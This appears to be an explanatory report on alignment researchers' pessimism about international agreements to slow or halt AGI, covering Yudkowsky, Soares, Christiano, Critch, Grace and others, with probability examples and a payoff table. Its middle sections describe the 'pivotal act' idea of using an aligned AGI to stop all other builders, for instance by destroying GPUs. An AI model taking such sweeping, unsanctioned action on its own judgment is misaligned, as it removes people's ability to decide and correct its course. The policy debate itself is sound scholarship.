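# Alignment researchers' pessimism about international coordination to restrain AGI

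## The claim, its authors and what counts as restraint

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than people. Neither term has an exact threshold. A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, loosely describes AGI as a single system with a wide range of human-level cognitive abilities. The reviewer adds that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the writers most alarmed by the prospect of AGI, avoid the term in a recent book because people disagree so much about its meaning.

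Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, so that it does not cause a catastrophe. In 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, Rohin Shah, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, defined it more simply as making sure that a model does good things and not bad things, though he thought this was perhaps a bit broader than alignment. Nobody knows how long it will take to align a system as capable as AGI, and a laboratory might build one first. This possibility is the reason for the interest in restraint, which means not building an AI system that someone could build, or building it later. Rules on how developers work count as restraint only if they prevent or delay such a system.

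Much of the early argument came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California. It was still called the Singularity Institute when it published Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an early attempt to say what goal a very powerful AI ought to have. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". In this scenario, which I. J. Good proposed in 1965, machines smart enough to make themselves smarter would keep finding improvements and far surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky did his research at MIRI, and Soares led it during the years most relevant to this report.

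### What the pessimists held

Before 2023 Yudkowsky, Soares and others of like mind held that states and laboratories could not agree to slow or limit work on AGI, and keep to the agreement, within the time they had. "Pessimists" means the people who held this view, whatever they thought about alignment itself. (Yudkowsky was gloomy about both, which makes the two easy to confuse.) The main statements are these:

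- Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, rated slowing a dangerous technology as difficult and halting it as close to impossible.
- *Inadequate Equilibria* (November 2017) is Yudkowsky's book on why societies leave solvable problems unsolved.
- In a discussion of September 2021, which MIRI published that November, Yudkowsky said that a few cooperating governments could not stop the next builder.
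- "AGI Ruin" (June 2022) is Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe; on agreements, it held that joint abstention by the powerful would only postpone the deadline.
- Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (October), argued that governments which had not banned risky virus research after COVID-19 would not coordinate on AI.

The first of these texts is a chapter in an academic volume, Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and reasons mainly from what a powerful AI might be able to do. The 2017 book argues for civilizational inadequacy, the thesis that institutions predictably fail even at problems with known solutions because nobody inside them gains by solving them. MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* (2017) conceded that the book "isn't about AI" but valued it for explaining the background models MIRI used to judge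 projects and strategies. The 2021 discussion is a lightly edited chat in which nearly everyone except Yudkowsky was anonymous. Soares's text is a short forum post about warning shots, which are harmful or alarming events, short of catastrophe, that show a danger is real. None of the five is a study of diplomacy or a systematic survey of past treaties. They may still be right, but they are better evidence of what the pessimists believed than of how states behave.

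How much time they had was uncertain. In a passage that MIRI printed at the head of the 2021 discussion, Soares put the odds of AGI by 2070 at around 85%. He also wrote that he would not be all that shocked to learn that some group had reached the brink of AGI, and that the news might come in two years, or in ten or twenty. Yudkowsky also considered a much shorter interval, the lag between the first project able to build AGI and the next, and spoke of three months or two years. An agreement could therefore come too late if it followed the first AGI, or if it came earlier but included too few parties to cover the projects close behind.

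The pessimists were predicting what others would do, and they could still want restraint very much. Yudkowsky and Soares have since called for a suspension of all efforts to make machines think, according to the Lawfare review. Pessimism may, however, make coordination less likely. Yudkowsky's preface to the 2021 discussion includes a reminder from Andrew Critch, another researcher on AI risk, that people who believe coordination is impossible will not attempt it. Yudkowsky added there that some leading people, at DeepMind and Anthropic for instance, seemed to him the sort who would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He was pessimistic about the period after the technology had spread beyond them.

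### Alignment researchers who differed

Pessimism about international agreement was never the common view among alignment researchers. Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo, Shah and Critch all disagreed with Yudkowsky, though on different points and to different degrees.

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) replied to "AGI Ruin" in the month it appeared. He agreed that "don't build powerful AI systems" looks like a difficult policy, because it needs geopolitical coordination of a kind that has often failed even when the stakes were unambiguous and the temptation to defect was much weaker. In 2019 he had given humanity even odds of rising to a novel problem with very large stakes, but COVID-19 lowered his confidence. He still gave a policy change, such as limits on powerful computers, much higher odds than Yudkowsky gave survival overall, even though it would be an unusual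 success by historical standards. He wrote that preferring another route would require extreme confidence about the details of government, and that Yudkowsky did not seem to know enough about them to have it.

The other route was the pivotal act, Yudkowsky's term for one large action, taken with an aligned AGI, that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. Critch argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that the arguments for such an act are flawed and that the intention to carry one out harms the institutions that adopt it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he instead proposed changing course through many acts by many people and institutions. He admitted that this requires more coordination, but thought that it might be more feasible and involve less extreme risks. He and Yudkowsky thus disagree partly about which of these two unlikely routes is more likely to succeed.

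Shah differs more on technical questions. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he said he expected that people would see the problems coming and could work on many of them in advance. This bears on international agreement only indirectly, because governments can more easily negotiate over a danger they can see. His colleagues disagreed with one another. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists eight team members' anonymous views on each argument, sorted from agreement to disagreement.

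### Three claims that people run together

"Coordination won't work" can mean that restraint is impossible, that it is possible but too slow, or that it would not help without technical progress. The pessimists' writing supports each of these readings in different places. The distinction matters because different evidence would count against each.

The clearest source for the first version, impossibility, is Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, which sorts strategies by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs enough will, talent and money in one place to carry out a specific task. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as the voters of a country or the member states of the United Nations. A unanimous strategy needs everybody, because a single defector or a small group can make it fail catastrophically. Yudkowsky called unanimous strategies unworkable and wrote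 that halting or relinquishing a technology "tends to require" one. A halt that every capable state and company kept for a long time would refute this version.

Yudkowsky put slowing a technology in a milder class, the "difficult majoritarian strategy", which is sometimes workable for people who have decades. He allowed that such efforts have sometimes succeeded, but warned that history books leave out the far more numerous movements that came to nothing. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he argued, but vastly easier than achieving a global political change. Combined with Soares's two, ten or twenty years, this leads to the second claim, that the politics might work but finish only after AGI arrives. In 2022 Soares had some sympathy for the argument that sensible advisers would have more influence in twenty years, when they were more senior, although he doubted that they would have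 much real effect. A limit agreed quickly, even one short of a complete halt, would count against this second claim.

The third claim, that restraint would not help by itself, appears most plainly in the 2021 discussion. One participant asked whether Yudkowsky's outlook was grim for technical or social reasons. He answered that the reasons were technical, because even if the social situation improved vastly, neither a handful of projects nor a handful of major governments unwilling to start nuclear wars over AGI could stop somebody else from building it. The participant replied that this sounded like a coordination problem on the largest scale, since humanity as a whole was failing to coordinate on not building AGI. Yudkowsky said that he had not been considering a humanity with a collective telepathic mind, and that the problem was technical relative to any remotely plausible level of coordination.

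The participant had a point, because a delay is useless only if it runs out before researchers solve alignment and nobody can extend it. The third claim therefore depends on the first. It is also the hardest of the three to test. Even if a treaty came into force and everyone kept it, that would not disprove the claim until people saw what researchers had done with the extra years.

### Five steps of restraint

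Governments and laboratories do many things under the heading of AI safety, and only some of them touch what the pessimists said. One can arrange the measures in five steps, by how far each constrains development:

1. A shared statement. Scientists, companies or governments declare together that a danger exists or deserves priority. Nobody has to change what they are doing.
2. Exchange of information and testing. Developers and states tell one another about capabilities and incidents, or let outsiders test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.
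3. Duties on developers while development continues. A law obliges them to assess risks, report accidents or protect their models from theft, and leaves them free to build the next one.
4. A binding limit on what anyone may build. A legal obligation forbids or caps some development, for example training runs above a set amount of compute, the computing power that goes into a model.
5. A verified halt. The work stops, and each party has some means of checking that the others have stopped too (verification).

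The pessimists' claim concerned the fourth and fifth steps. The 2008 chapter discussed slowing and halting. Soares's test case was a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new properties (in the disputed cases, greater transmissibility or virulence). Their argument did not require governments to refuse to hold summits, sign declarations or fund testing, so evidence of the first three steps does not refute it by itself. That evidence can still matter. A government that tests frontier models acquires some of the skill it would need to police a limit, and a reporting duty may be so burdensome that it delays a system and so becomes a restraint. But someone has to show that link in the particular case. A declaration could just as easily satisfy the public demand for action and leave development unchanged.

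Some cases are hard to place on the scale. A laboratory that voluntarily pauses a training run is practising restraint, because it builds a system later than it could have. But the pause doesn't bind competitors, and the laboratory can end it at any time, so it is weak evidence of whether rivals can agree. A country that caps training within its borders reaches the fourth step domestically, but a binding international limit also requires a legal obligation between states. A treaty that its signatories ignored would match the pessimists' prediction, because their claim was about keeping an agreement as well as reaching one.

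The absence of an international limit on AGI is weaker evidence that agreement is impossible than it may seem. Agreement may just be late, or few governments may have seriously tried to reach one.

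## The pessimists' case: agreements could only postpone the danger

The pessimists expected an agreement on AGI to fail because of the number of people who would have to keep it and how quickly that number would grow, not because earlier negotiations had failed. Yudkowsky (2006) had drafted the argument about the number of people by the end of August 2006, two years before the book chapter appeared. He developed the argument about growth mainly in the discussion of September 2021 and in "AGI Ruin".

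### When a majority is not enough

Yudkowsky thought that whether AI requires a unanimous, majoritarian or local strategy depends on how much damage a single defector could do. If a defector can cause harm but not a global catastrophe, it is enough for most people to cooperate. He wrote that humanity was in this position before nuclear and biological weapons. If AI were similar, laws could help. A legislature might require researchers to report how they planned to make their systems "Friendly" (his word at the time for roughly what people now call aligned), or penalise those whose systems did damage. Such laws would miss some cases, but it might be enough for most AIs to be Friendly.

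If one defector can cause a global catastrophe, the cooperation of a majority does not protect anyone. Yudkowsky held that whether one defector is enough is a fact of nature, which people can no more decide than they can decide the speed of light. This seems right about what a given design could do once someone runs it, but less convincing about how many people are able to run it, since that also depends on factories, prices and export rules.

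Yudkowsky thought that only unanimity would help in one scenario, where a single AI could destroy humanity despite friendly AIs' efforts to protect it, and no AI was powerful enough to stop researchers from building more systems. Researchers would then be like someone dealing cards from a deck, who must eventually turn up the ace of clubs. He considered this combination unlikely and was glad of it, because he saw no hope for humanity if it held. He raised the same objection to developers who cap their AIs at a fixed level of ability. Unless the capped systems can defeat uncapped ones or prevent their creation, the caps don't remove the danger from AIs that other people keep building.

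His reason for ruling out unanimity was mostly arithmetical. Everybody would have to keep refraining, year after year, and eventually somebody would not, so he did not have to show that any particular government would refuse to cooperate. Near the end of the chapter he did remark that human institutions have rarely been that reliable, however hard they tried, and mentioned the close calls of the Cold War. He also expected the task to become harder with time, because more computing power reduces the theoretical understanding needed to build an AI but does nothing to make the AI friendly. He joked that, under a "law of mad science", the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

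That left local strategies. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence would probably increase in sharp jumps, so the future would depend mainly on whichever mind first passed some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. Under this "first-mover effect", people need to build a friendly AI only once and in one place, but they must succeed on the first try and before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. He took this "difficult local scenario" as his working assumption and kept the majoritarian approach in reserve in case the jumps did not come. From the beginning, then, he paired his pessimism about agreement with an alternative, a single project that could succeed without anyone else's consent.

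### From spreading hardware to the pivotal act

"AGI Ruin" repeats this reasoning fourteen years later and adds a timetable. In point 4, Yudkowsky answers people who propose that humanity simply decide not to build AGI. He wrote that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train most AI models, are everywhere, and that researchers constantly improve their algorithms and publish them. He predicted that two years after the leading actor has the capability to destroy the world, five other actors will have it too, followed by still weaker actors with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power.

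If all the powerful actors refrain together, they gain only the time that a weaker actor needs to catch up, and then they face the same problem again. In Yudkowsky's view, they could remove this deadline only by completely halting progress in both hardware and software across the whole Earth. He did not explain why both must stop, but the reason is fairly clear. Better algorithms would let existing chips do more each year, and better chips would put existing algorithms within reach of more people.

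He gave no data for the five actors or the two years, and the intervals in his writing vary from three months to three years. The general argument doesn't depend on exact figures, because it works whenever the number of capable actors keeps rising. But its practical force depends heavily on how fast that number rises. If the five followers needed twenty years instead of two, the leading states would have time to negotiate with each of them, and researchers would have time to work.

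The deadline mattered to Yudkowsky's argument because he also claimed, in the same list, that people must align a dangerously capable system on the first critical try, since a failure would kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from it. He wrote that a limit on either time or retries would be a terrible challenge by historical standards, and that humanity faces both. He also wrote that none of the difficulties he listed was impossible in principle for a science with a hundred years and unlimited retries. On his own account, then, an agreement that gave researchers decades would help a great deal, even though it would not give them retries. But he doubted that any agreement could last that long.

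Point 5 addresses the common suggestion of building only systems that are too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky compared such systems to a sponge, which is very safe but doesn't stop Facebook AI Research, Meta's laboratory, from destroying the world six months later. He used this laboratory as his standard example because, in his view, its leaders openly disdained all talk of AGI safety.

In point 6, Yudkowsky argued that a pivotal act is necessary. If restraint by the powerful only delays the deadline, and a safe but weak system doesn't affect the other builders at all, then whoever has an aligned AGI first must use it to stop the rest while few others can build one. His usual example was to "burn all GPUs" by having an AGI design tiny machines that find and destroy the chips. He said he did not actually advocate this, but offered it as a mild overestimate of the power required and as a test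 for alignment proposals. Anyone with a clever method should ask whether it would work on a system able to do this much. He also said that every pivotal act he knew of was outside the range of policies people are willing to discuss, and that he expected this to continue.

In point 7, Yudkowsky rejected a gentler version, the "pivotal weak act", which would use an AI too weak to be dangerous and still prevent all other AGIs for a year or more. He believed that no such act exists. People cannot stop the other builders today, he argued, because the builders don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as those who want to stop them. An AI that could stop them would therefore have to do what people cannot, and weakness alone would not make such an AI safe. He mocked the idea of improving public debate by having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. Even if this worked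 and somebody also stopped Facebook's laboratory, an eager open-source project might still destroy the world a year later.

Yudkowsky's argument that a superhuman system is needed relies on pessimism about agreement, because it assumes that the other builders will continue to resist. If their governments agreed to limit them, the opposition that makes the problem unsolvable today would be smaller, and ordinary inspectors might do part of what Yudkowsky wanted from an AGI. A treaty that controlled all advanced chips would have some of the effect of burning them. This is a separate reason to doubt his conclusion, in addition to Critch's objection that pursuing a pivotal act damages the institutions involved. One can accept points 5 and 7 entirely and still think that Yudkowsky gave up on the political route too early.

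### The discussion of September 2021

Yudkowsky had explained that judgment at more length nine months before "AGI Ruin", in the chat that MIRI published. His example of adequate coordination came from one of his stories, in which a whole world shuts down progress in its computing industry and manufactures powerful computers only in a single hidden base. He said Earth was never going to do this, which is why he called the problem technical.

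When Yudkowsky used the word "technical," he was treating the social situation as roughly fixed, without implying that it was good, and asking what researchers would have to achieve within it. One participant asked whether a handful of coordinated projects would fail because they could not build an aligned AGI or because an aligned AGI could not stop the next group. Yudkowsky replied that they would fail to build one, because a system strong enough to stop others is too hard to align in the three months or two years before those others build their own.

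A participant then restated the position in general terms. The nearest competitor is at most *N* years behind, where *N* is less than two, and getting from being able to build an AGI to being able to build an aligned one takes longer than *N* years. Suppose an agreement holds the competitors back for a further *D* years, and alignment takes *A* years. The agreement helps decisively if *A* is no greater than *N* + *D*. If *N* were two, a one-year delay would be enough if alignment takes three years, but useless by this standard if it takes thirty. Yudkowsky's verdict that agreements only postpone the danger therefore depends on two estimates, that *A* is large and that *D* is small. Someone who thinks alignment will take only a few years could accept everything he believed about governments and still think a short agreement well worth having.

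The same participant asked why the competitors would go ahead at all, since nobody actually wants an unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky replied that many builders would be enthusiastic about one, because they would expect it to be exciting or profitable and would not expect it to destroy the world. He also described how the spread might go in practice:

- DeepMind builds the first AGI, and perhaps China, France or someone else steals the code at once and runs it with more computing power.
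- If nobody steals it, another developer gets there within about a year. Should this be Anthropic, he could imagine it also holding back.
- Within two years the technology begins to reach Facebook's laboratory, hobbyists at home, and intelligence agencies that steal copies from one another.

Restraint by some of these actors would not help much. The intelligence services of China, Russia and France might all steal the code, and China and Russia might sensibly decide not to run it, but France could give it to three French companies. In another version of the scenario, three factions avoid turning the system up to a lethal level, but a fourth turns it up that far. These are stories rather than forecasts with probabilities attached, but they show that Yudkowsky worried less about a great power refusing to sign a treaty than about small actors and thieves, whom a treaty between governments reaches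 only indirectly.

He blamed part of the spread on ordinary scientific incentives. He described the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers used up by publishing, which brought them status and higher pay. A result kept quiet inside a laboratory uses up little of this time. Announcing it uses more, followed by publishing a paper that explains the method, then the code, and finally the trained model. He did not expect people to act against their incentives, so he wanted laboratories, DeepMind above all, to let researchers keep discoveries secret without losing promotions. Laboratories would have to begin early, because if one waited until its system was obviously going to become an AGI, nearly everything others needed would already be public, and those others would need only about three more months.

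Yudkowsky did not know how to slow the next competitor by more than a couple of years "even in plausible-best-case scenarios". In such scenarios, national security officials might persuade their foreign counterparts that stealing and running AGI code is as bad as launching a full nuclear strike. More laboratories might stop publishing, and if several of them had an AGI, they might agree not to race. Yudkowsky said he could see how to try these things but was not sure anyone could do them in real life, and he thought none of them would save humanity without progress on alignment.

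#### Whether public fear would help

One participant asked whether it was hopeless to make the public so afraid of AGI research that every project became difficult. Yudkowsky replied that this might delay AGI by perhaps three months, while losing a great deal of goodwill, or perhaps by two years, and asked what the delay would be for if everyone died at the end of it. He also raised a risk that he thought advocates of delay might overlook: if researchers unexpectedly found a way to align AGI, a frightened public might make it impossible to run the project that could use it. A second participant thought public fear could block such a project, but that this was nowhere near certain.

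His main worry was that opportunistic officials might use the fear to tell the public "We must have Our AGI first", so that it would be good and their side could win. He found this much more realistic than a plan in which clever people steer a panic in exactly the right direction. The resulting government project would also be harder to improve than DeepMind. He did not want to dismiss the strategy altogether, but he said that it looked likely to backfire and that nobody had described how it ended in victory.

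A participant offered the counterexample that public opposition to the genetic manipulation of humans had surely slowed that research by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that the public had been hostile to the research from the start, had not tolerated good forms of it either, and had driven the science into other countries. He thought the case showed that public fear is powerful and that nobody controls it.

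This reply is stronger against some plans than others. A plan to frighten the public away from reckless projects while a careful one goes ahead works only if the public distinguishes between them, and Yudkowsky had good reason to doubt that it would. But if the goal is to restrain all projects, hostility that stops good and bad ones alike would be enough, provided the work did not move abroad. The reply's point about other countries still stands, but it is an argument for making the restraint international.

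Unlike most of what he said that day, the prediction about officials can be tested before anyone builds an AGI. If frightened governments responded mainly by limiting their own developers, he would have been wrong. He gave no earlier case in which fear of a technology led to a race to develop it, though the idea that a dangerous thing is safest in one's own hands is plausible.

#### What he conceded

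Yudkowsky's preface, written after the discussion, is noticeably less bleak about the leading laboratories than the chat is. He thought some of their leaders would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and he wrote that anyone with the same preference should be willing to join Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, or whoever else was ahead and seemed to share it, without being too picky. He also granted that a delay has some value even if nothing comes of it, because if other parties jump in and the world ends a year later, that is still better than its ending immediately. "Maybe the horse will sing", he added, alluding to a folktale in which a condemned man gains a year of life by promising to teach the king's horse to sing.

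This answers his own question about what a delay is for. People live their lives for another year, and something that nobody expects may happen. He repeatedly told the participants to prepare for a "miracle", meaning some way in which his picture of the situation turned out to be wrong. A longer delay should then be more valuable, because it leaves more time for such a surprise. Two years might not be much, but by this reasoning they probably have some value.

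Critch's warning that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, repeated in the preface, also concerns more than morale. In the discussion itself, Yudkowsky mentioned builders so worried about a coming arms race that they push their system too far too early, and everybody dies. Builders could do this without being reckless if they believed that others would not wait. An influential argument that agreement is hopeless gives them a reason to believe that.

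### Six actors who each refrain

Nobody has measured the probability that an actor will refrain from building a dangerous AGI, but a hypothetical calculation illustrates how much depends on the number of actors. Suppose there are six, Yudkowsky's leader and the five that follow it, and each refrains with probability 0.9 in any given year, whatever the others do. The probability that all six refrain is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, for one year and 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.15, for three years.

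Each of these actors is fairly reliable alone, with a 73% chance of not building for three years, but at least one of the six will probably build before the end of the second year. For a 90% chance that all six refrain for ten years, each would need about a 99.8% chance of refraining each year. The odds are much worse if the number of actors grows. With six actors in the first year, twelve in the second and twenty-four in the third, the chance that they all refrain through the third year falls from 15% to about 1%. This is much like the card dealing in the 2008 chapter, with more people dealing each year.

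None of the six has to be malicious. EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse* describes a situation in which many well-meaning agents can each do something harmful without knowing it is harmful. The more of them who act on their own judgment, the more likely it is that one goes ahead. Examples include one country using geoengineering against climate change, and the person who introduced rabbits to Australia. Yudkowsky's enthusiastic builders, who do not expect their AGI to destroy the world, fit this description well. The suggested remedies are to deliberate with the others before acting or to decide by a common procedure, both of which make each agent's choice depend on the choices of the others.

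The calculation leaves out this kind of dependence. States that sign a treaty watch one another, and each may refrain because it expects the others to. Suppose that in any year the treaty either holds for everyone, with probability 0.9, or collapses for everyone. Each actor is as reliable as before, but the chance that all six refrain is 0.9 for one year and 0.73 for three. If instead no two actors ever defected in the same year, the one-year chance would be 0.4. The same individual reliability is thus compatible with a one-year chance anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, so inferring that someone will soon defect from the fact that each actor might requires knowing how their choices are connected.

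Inspections and penalties could also make each actor more reliable. If each actor's chance of refraining in a given year rose from 0.9 to 0.99, the probability that all six would refrain for three years would be 0.83, even if their choices were independent. But if each actor suspected the others of cheating and its own yearly chance of refraining fell to 0.7, the probability that all six would refrain for even one year would be only 0.12. A treaty without credible verification might therefore perform worse than the simple calculation suggests, which gives the pessimists some support.

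It is difficult to decide how many parties an agreement should include. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) treats the ethical development of AI as a social dilemma, in which nobody has an individual incentive to cooperate although everyone would be best off if all did. In its mathematical model of how strategies spread through a population, chance can help to make cooperation viable, and the results favour attempting coordination in smaller groups. The six-actor example also favours a smaller group, since three actors, each with a 0.9 probability of refraining for a year, would all refrain with a probability of 0.73. But Yudkowsky's objection concerned the builders outside the group. A small agreement is easier to keep, but it leaves more builders unrestrained unless its members can also stop newcomers from acquiring the means to build.

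If a few states controlled who could buy advanced chips, the number of capable actors might stay at six or even fall, and the steep decline in the example would not occur. Such controls would be weaker against theft, because a thief takes a finished system and needs only enough hardware to run it. They also wouldn't stop algorithms from improving, which is why "AGI Ruin" calls for a halt to progress in both hardware and algorithms. How long the controls would work depends on how much computing power AGI needs.

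In a comment of 25 September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that efforts on the scale of the Second World War would begin to gain significant amounts of time, but that nobody would approach this scale before the world ended. He later changed his view "somewhat" because of an argument by Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk. Shulman had pointed out that AI chips have only one supply chain, and that it runs through the Dutch company ASML, the only manufacturer of the lithography machines that print their circuits. Yudkowsky concluded that the level of cooperation seen in the First World War might perhaps be enough to lock up AI chips, which is still an enormous demand but well short of unanimity.

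## The opposing case: slowing AI was dismissed without being examined

By September 2021 Yudkowsky was at least asking what a wartime effort to control chips could achieve. During 2022, several people who also took the danger seriously complained that almost nobody around them had asked. They thought alignment researchers had dismissed slowing AI without finding out how hard it would be, though they did not claim to know that it would work.

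In *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*, posted on 5 April, the pseudonymous lc (2022) complained that alignment researchers had dismissed slowing AI without examining it. Three days earlier, Yudkowsky had published MIRI's "Death With Dignity" strategy, in which he repeated that restraint by the leading laboratories would gain perhaps a year. lc compared AGI to Iran's nuclear programme from Israel's point of view. Israel builds missile defences, but it also persuades allies to impose sanctions, sabotages Iranian facilities and tries to get nuclear scientists to defect. lc argued that an Israeli strategist would not be satisfied to hear that Iran will get the bomb eventually, because that isn't certain, it may not happen in the lifetime of today's Israelis, and every day without an Iranian bomb is worth having.

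lc thought that people who expected AGI to kill everyone, and had little hope for alignment, should value delay in the same way and try to talk researchers at the leading laboratories out of their work. (lc wanted persuasion and nonviolent pressure, not sabotage.) lc had tried this once, with EleutherAI, a non-profit group that was releasing large language models to the public. After an hour or so of polite argument in the group's chat room, some members admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing impressive work. lc had the impression that it helped but did not know.

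One reader objected that Iran is a single state with a limited supply of engineers and centrifuges, whereas AI has practically unlimited researchers, laboratories and GPUs. lc agreed that delay would fail if builders ever needed only more computing power, but believed that few organisations were producing the important ideas yet. lc therefore largely agreed with Yudkowsky about the eventual danger but disagreed strongly about what could be done in the meantime.

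### Two standards of ambition

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published that December, made the case most fully. Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI. She had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, but she thought the first guess should be "probably", and that such a large range of options deserved some thought before anyone rejected it.

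Her main complaint was a double standard. She described people who spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence and then gave up. When others suggested stopping the dangerous machine instead, the same people called it hopeless because it would require coordinating so many people. In technical alignment, she wrote, researchers had made enormous efforts to overcome enormous difficulties. Had they judged alignment by the standard they applied to slowing AI, Yudkowsky would have given up in 2005 when he noticed an obstacle.

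Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had already heard this argument from people who work on AI policy. That summer, in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (Alexander, 2022), he wrote that an agreement with China sounded really hard. When he told them this, they asked whether it was harder than the technical alignment problem, and he replied, "Okay, fine, you win this one".

The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that slowing AI is feasible, since both tasks could be nearly impossible. The pessimists also had a reason for treating the two differently. Yudkowsky had argued in a 2008 chapter that a difficult task in one place is easier than a political change that needs most of the world to cooperate. Rohin Shah, commenting on a draft of Grace's essay, said his own limited resources seemed better spent on alignment. That is a sensible choice for one researcher, but it would not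 justify a whole community in discouraging people with other skills from working on slowing AI. Grace noted that plenty of people outside the AI safety community could do that work.

### Technologies that people have held back

Grace denied that slowing a technology would be a radical step. She listed technologies that she guessed were very valuable but that people had delayed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research. One example was a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that she said kills 500,000 people a year. The FDA, the US drug regulator, banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

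She also pointed to unintended delays. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illness. She concluded that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces pushing them are weaker than most people think.

The list is less persuasive for AI than it looks, because many of these technologies had few determined buyers. Hardly anyone stood to make a fortune from cloning humans, and the benefits of geoengineering would go to everybody, including those who didn't pay. Penicillin was valuable but overlooked, whereas nobody is overlooking AI. Alexander himself, years later, doubted that anyone had ever banned something so economically valuable and so far along, and done it competently enough to be a model for AI. Grace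 also includes nuclear technology, but one reader pointed out that the world had obstructed nuclear power much more than nuclear weapons. If AI followed the same course, medicine and industry would lose useful systems while armies kept building dangerous ones.

Several of the delays were also limited to one country. The FDA could stop trials only in the United States, and the pessimists had never doubted that one country could obstruct its own researchers.

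Grace's best example is the genetic manipulation of human beings. It could make a country more competitive, yet to her knowledge hardly anyone pursues it, even without an explicit agreement between countries. She mentioned the exception, a scientist in China who went to prison for editing the genes of embryos that became babies. One violation followed by a prison sentence is a success by the ordinary standards of regulation, but on Yudkowsky's assumptions about AGI, one violation would kill everyone.

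### Coordination without a treaty

When people hear "coordination", Grace wrote, they tend to imagine a central agreement among all parties, each of whom is constantly tempted to break it. But large numbers of people also behave alike without any agreement:

- Almost nobody eats sand, because almost everybody knows that it would do them no good.
- People who find Victorian clothes beautiful still don't wear them in the street, because nobody else does.
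- Norms about acceptable speech can spread from a small core of believers, once people fear punishment for failing to punish others.

Grace argued that if AI is as dangerous as the pessimists say, building it is like eating sand. A rational person would not want to do it even if there were no rivals, so spreading good information might be much of what is needed to prevent it. If fewer people were convinced, stigma could still reduce the number willing to take part, or many countries could separately pass similar laws, since every government has reason to fear losing power to systems it cannot control.

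Grace's argument does answer the calculation that treats potential defectors as independent, because actors who share a belief or a norm don't choose independently. But her examples show only that a norm can keep a behaviour rare. Some people do eat sand, which doesn't endanger everyone else. In Yudkowsky's terms these are majoritarian successes, and he had argued that restraining AGI might require unanimity. Grace acknowledged that irrational people and people with unusual values would remain a problem. Whether they could build AGI depends on how much money and equipment it requires, which the comparison with sand leaves out.

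Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, raised a further objection. Grace had counted many different measures as slowing AI, including persuading researchers and funders to stop advancing it, regulating the production and trade of chips, lobbying laboratories to agree in advance on when to pause, moving investment towards safety research, and publishing fewer results. Brundage replied that these measures differ in nature, that people were already pursuing many of them, and that several don't slow AI as he defined it. By his definition, slowing AI meant reducing the rate at which the world's best or average systems improve, whether or not anyone deploys them. He thought many of her arguments answered misconceptions about AI policy in general.

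He was right that the mixture matters. Most of Grace's measures fall short of a binding limit, and some, such as writing opinion pieces, restrain nobody directly. She can show that people have wrongly ignored these options without showing that states could agree to the kind of limit the pessimists had in mind. The boundary between slowing deployment and slowing research is not sharp, though. Another reader asked Brundage whether holding back deployment would also slow research by reducing funding. He answered that much of the progress had other causes, such as cheaper chips and the hiring of researchers, but that this might change.

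### Whether there is a race to win

Alexander's post had collected three main objections to slowing AI, and the first was that the wrong people would win the race. A campaign to shame AI companies would hurt those most capable of shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He admitted that he had made up the dates, and that if the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might transform alignment. Shah similarly worried that the public might demand laws limiting "AGI companies", and that these would bind companies with safety teams but miss competitors who said they were only building powerful tools.

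Grace replied by asking what kind of game the builders are playing. In her simplest version, two players each choose whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. She then changed the rules so that any building destroys everything, and finally so that it does so with a probability of one half. The payoffs to one player under these rules are:

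| Game | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Certain destruction | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Even odds of destruction | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the arms race, building is better whatever the rival does. When destruction is certain, building is always worse, so having a rival gives nobody a reason to hurry. When the odds of destruction are even, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does, so mutual restraint is stable as long as each side trusts the other to keep to it.

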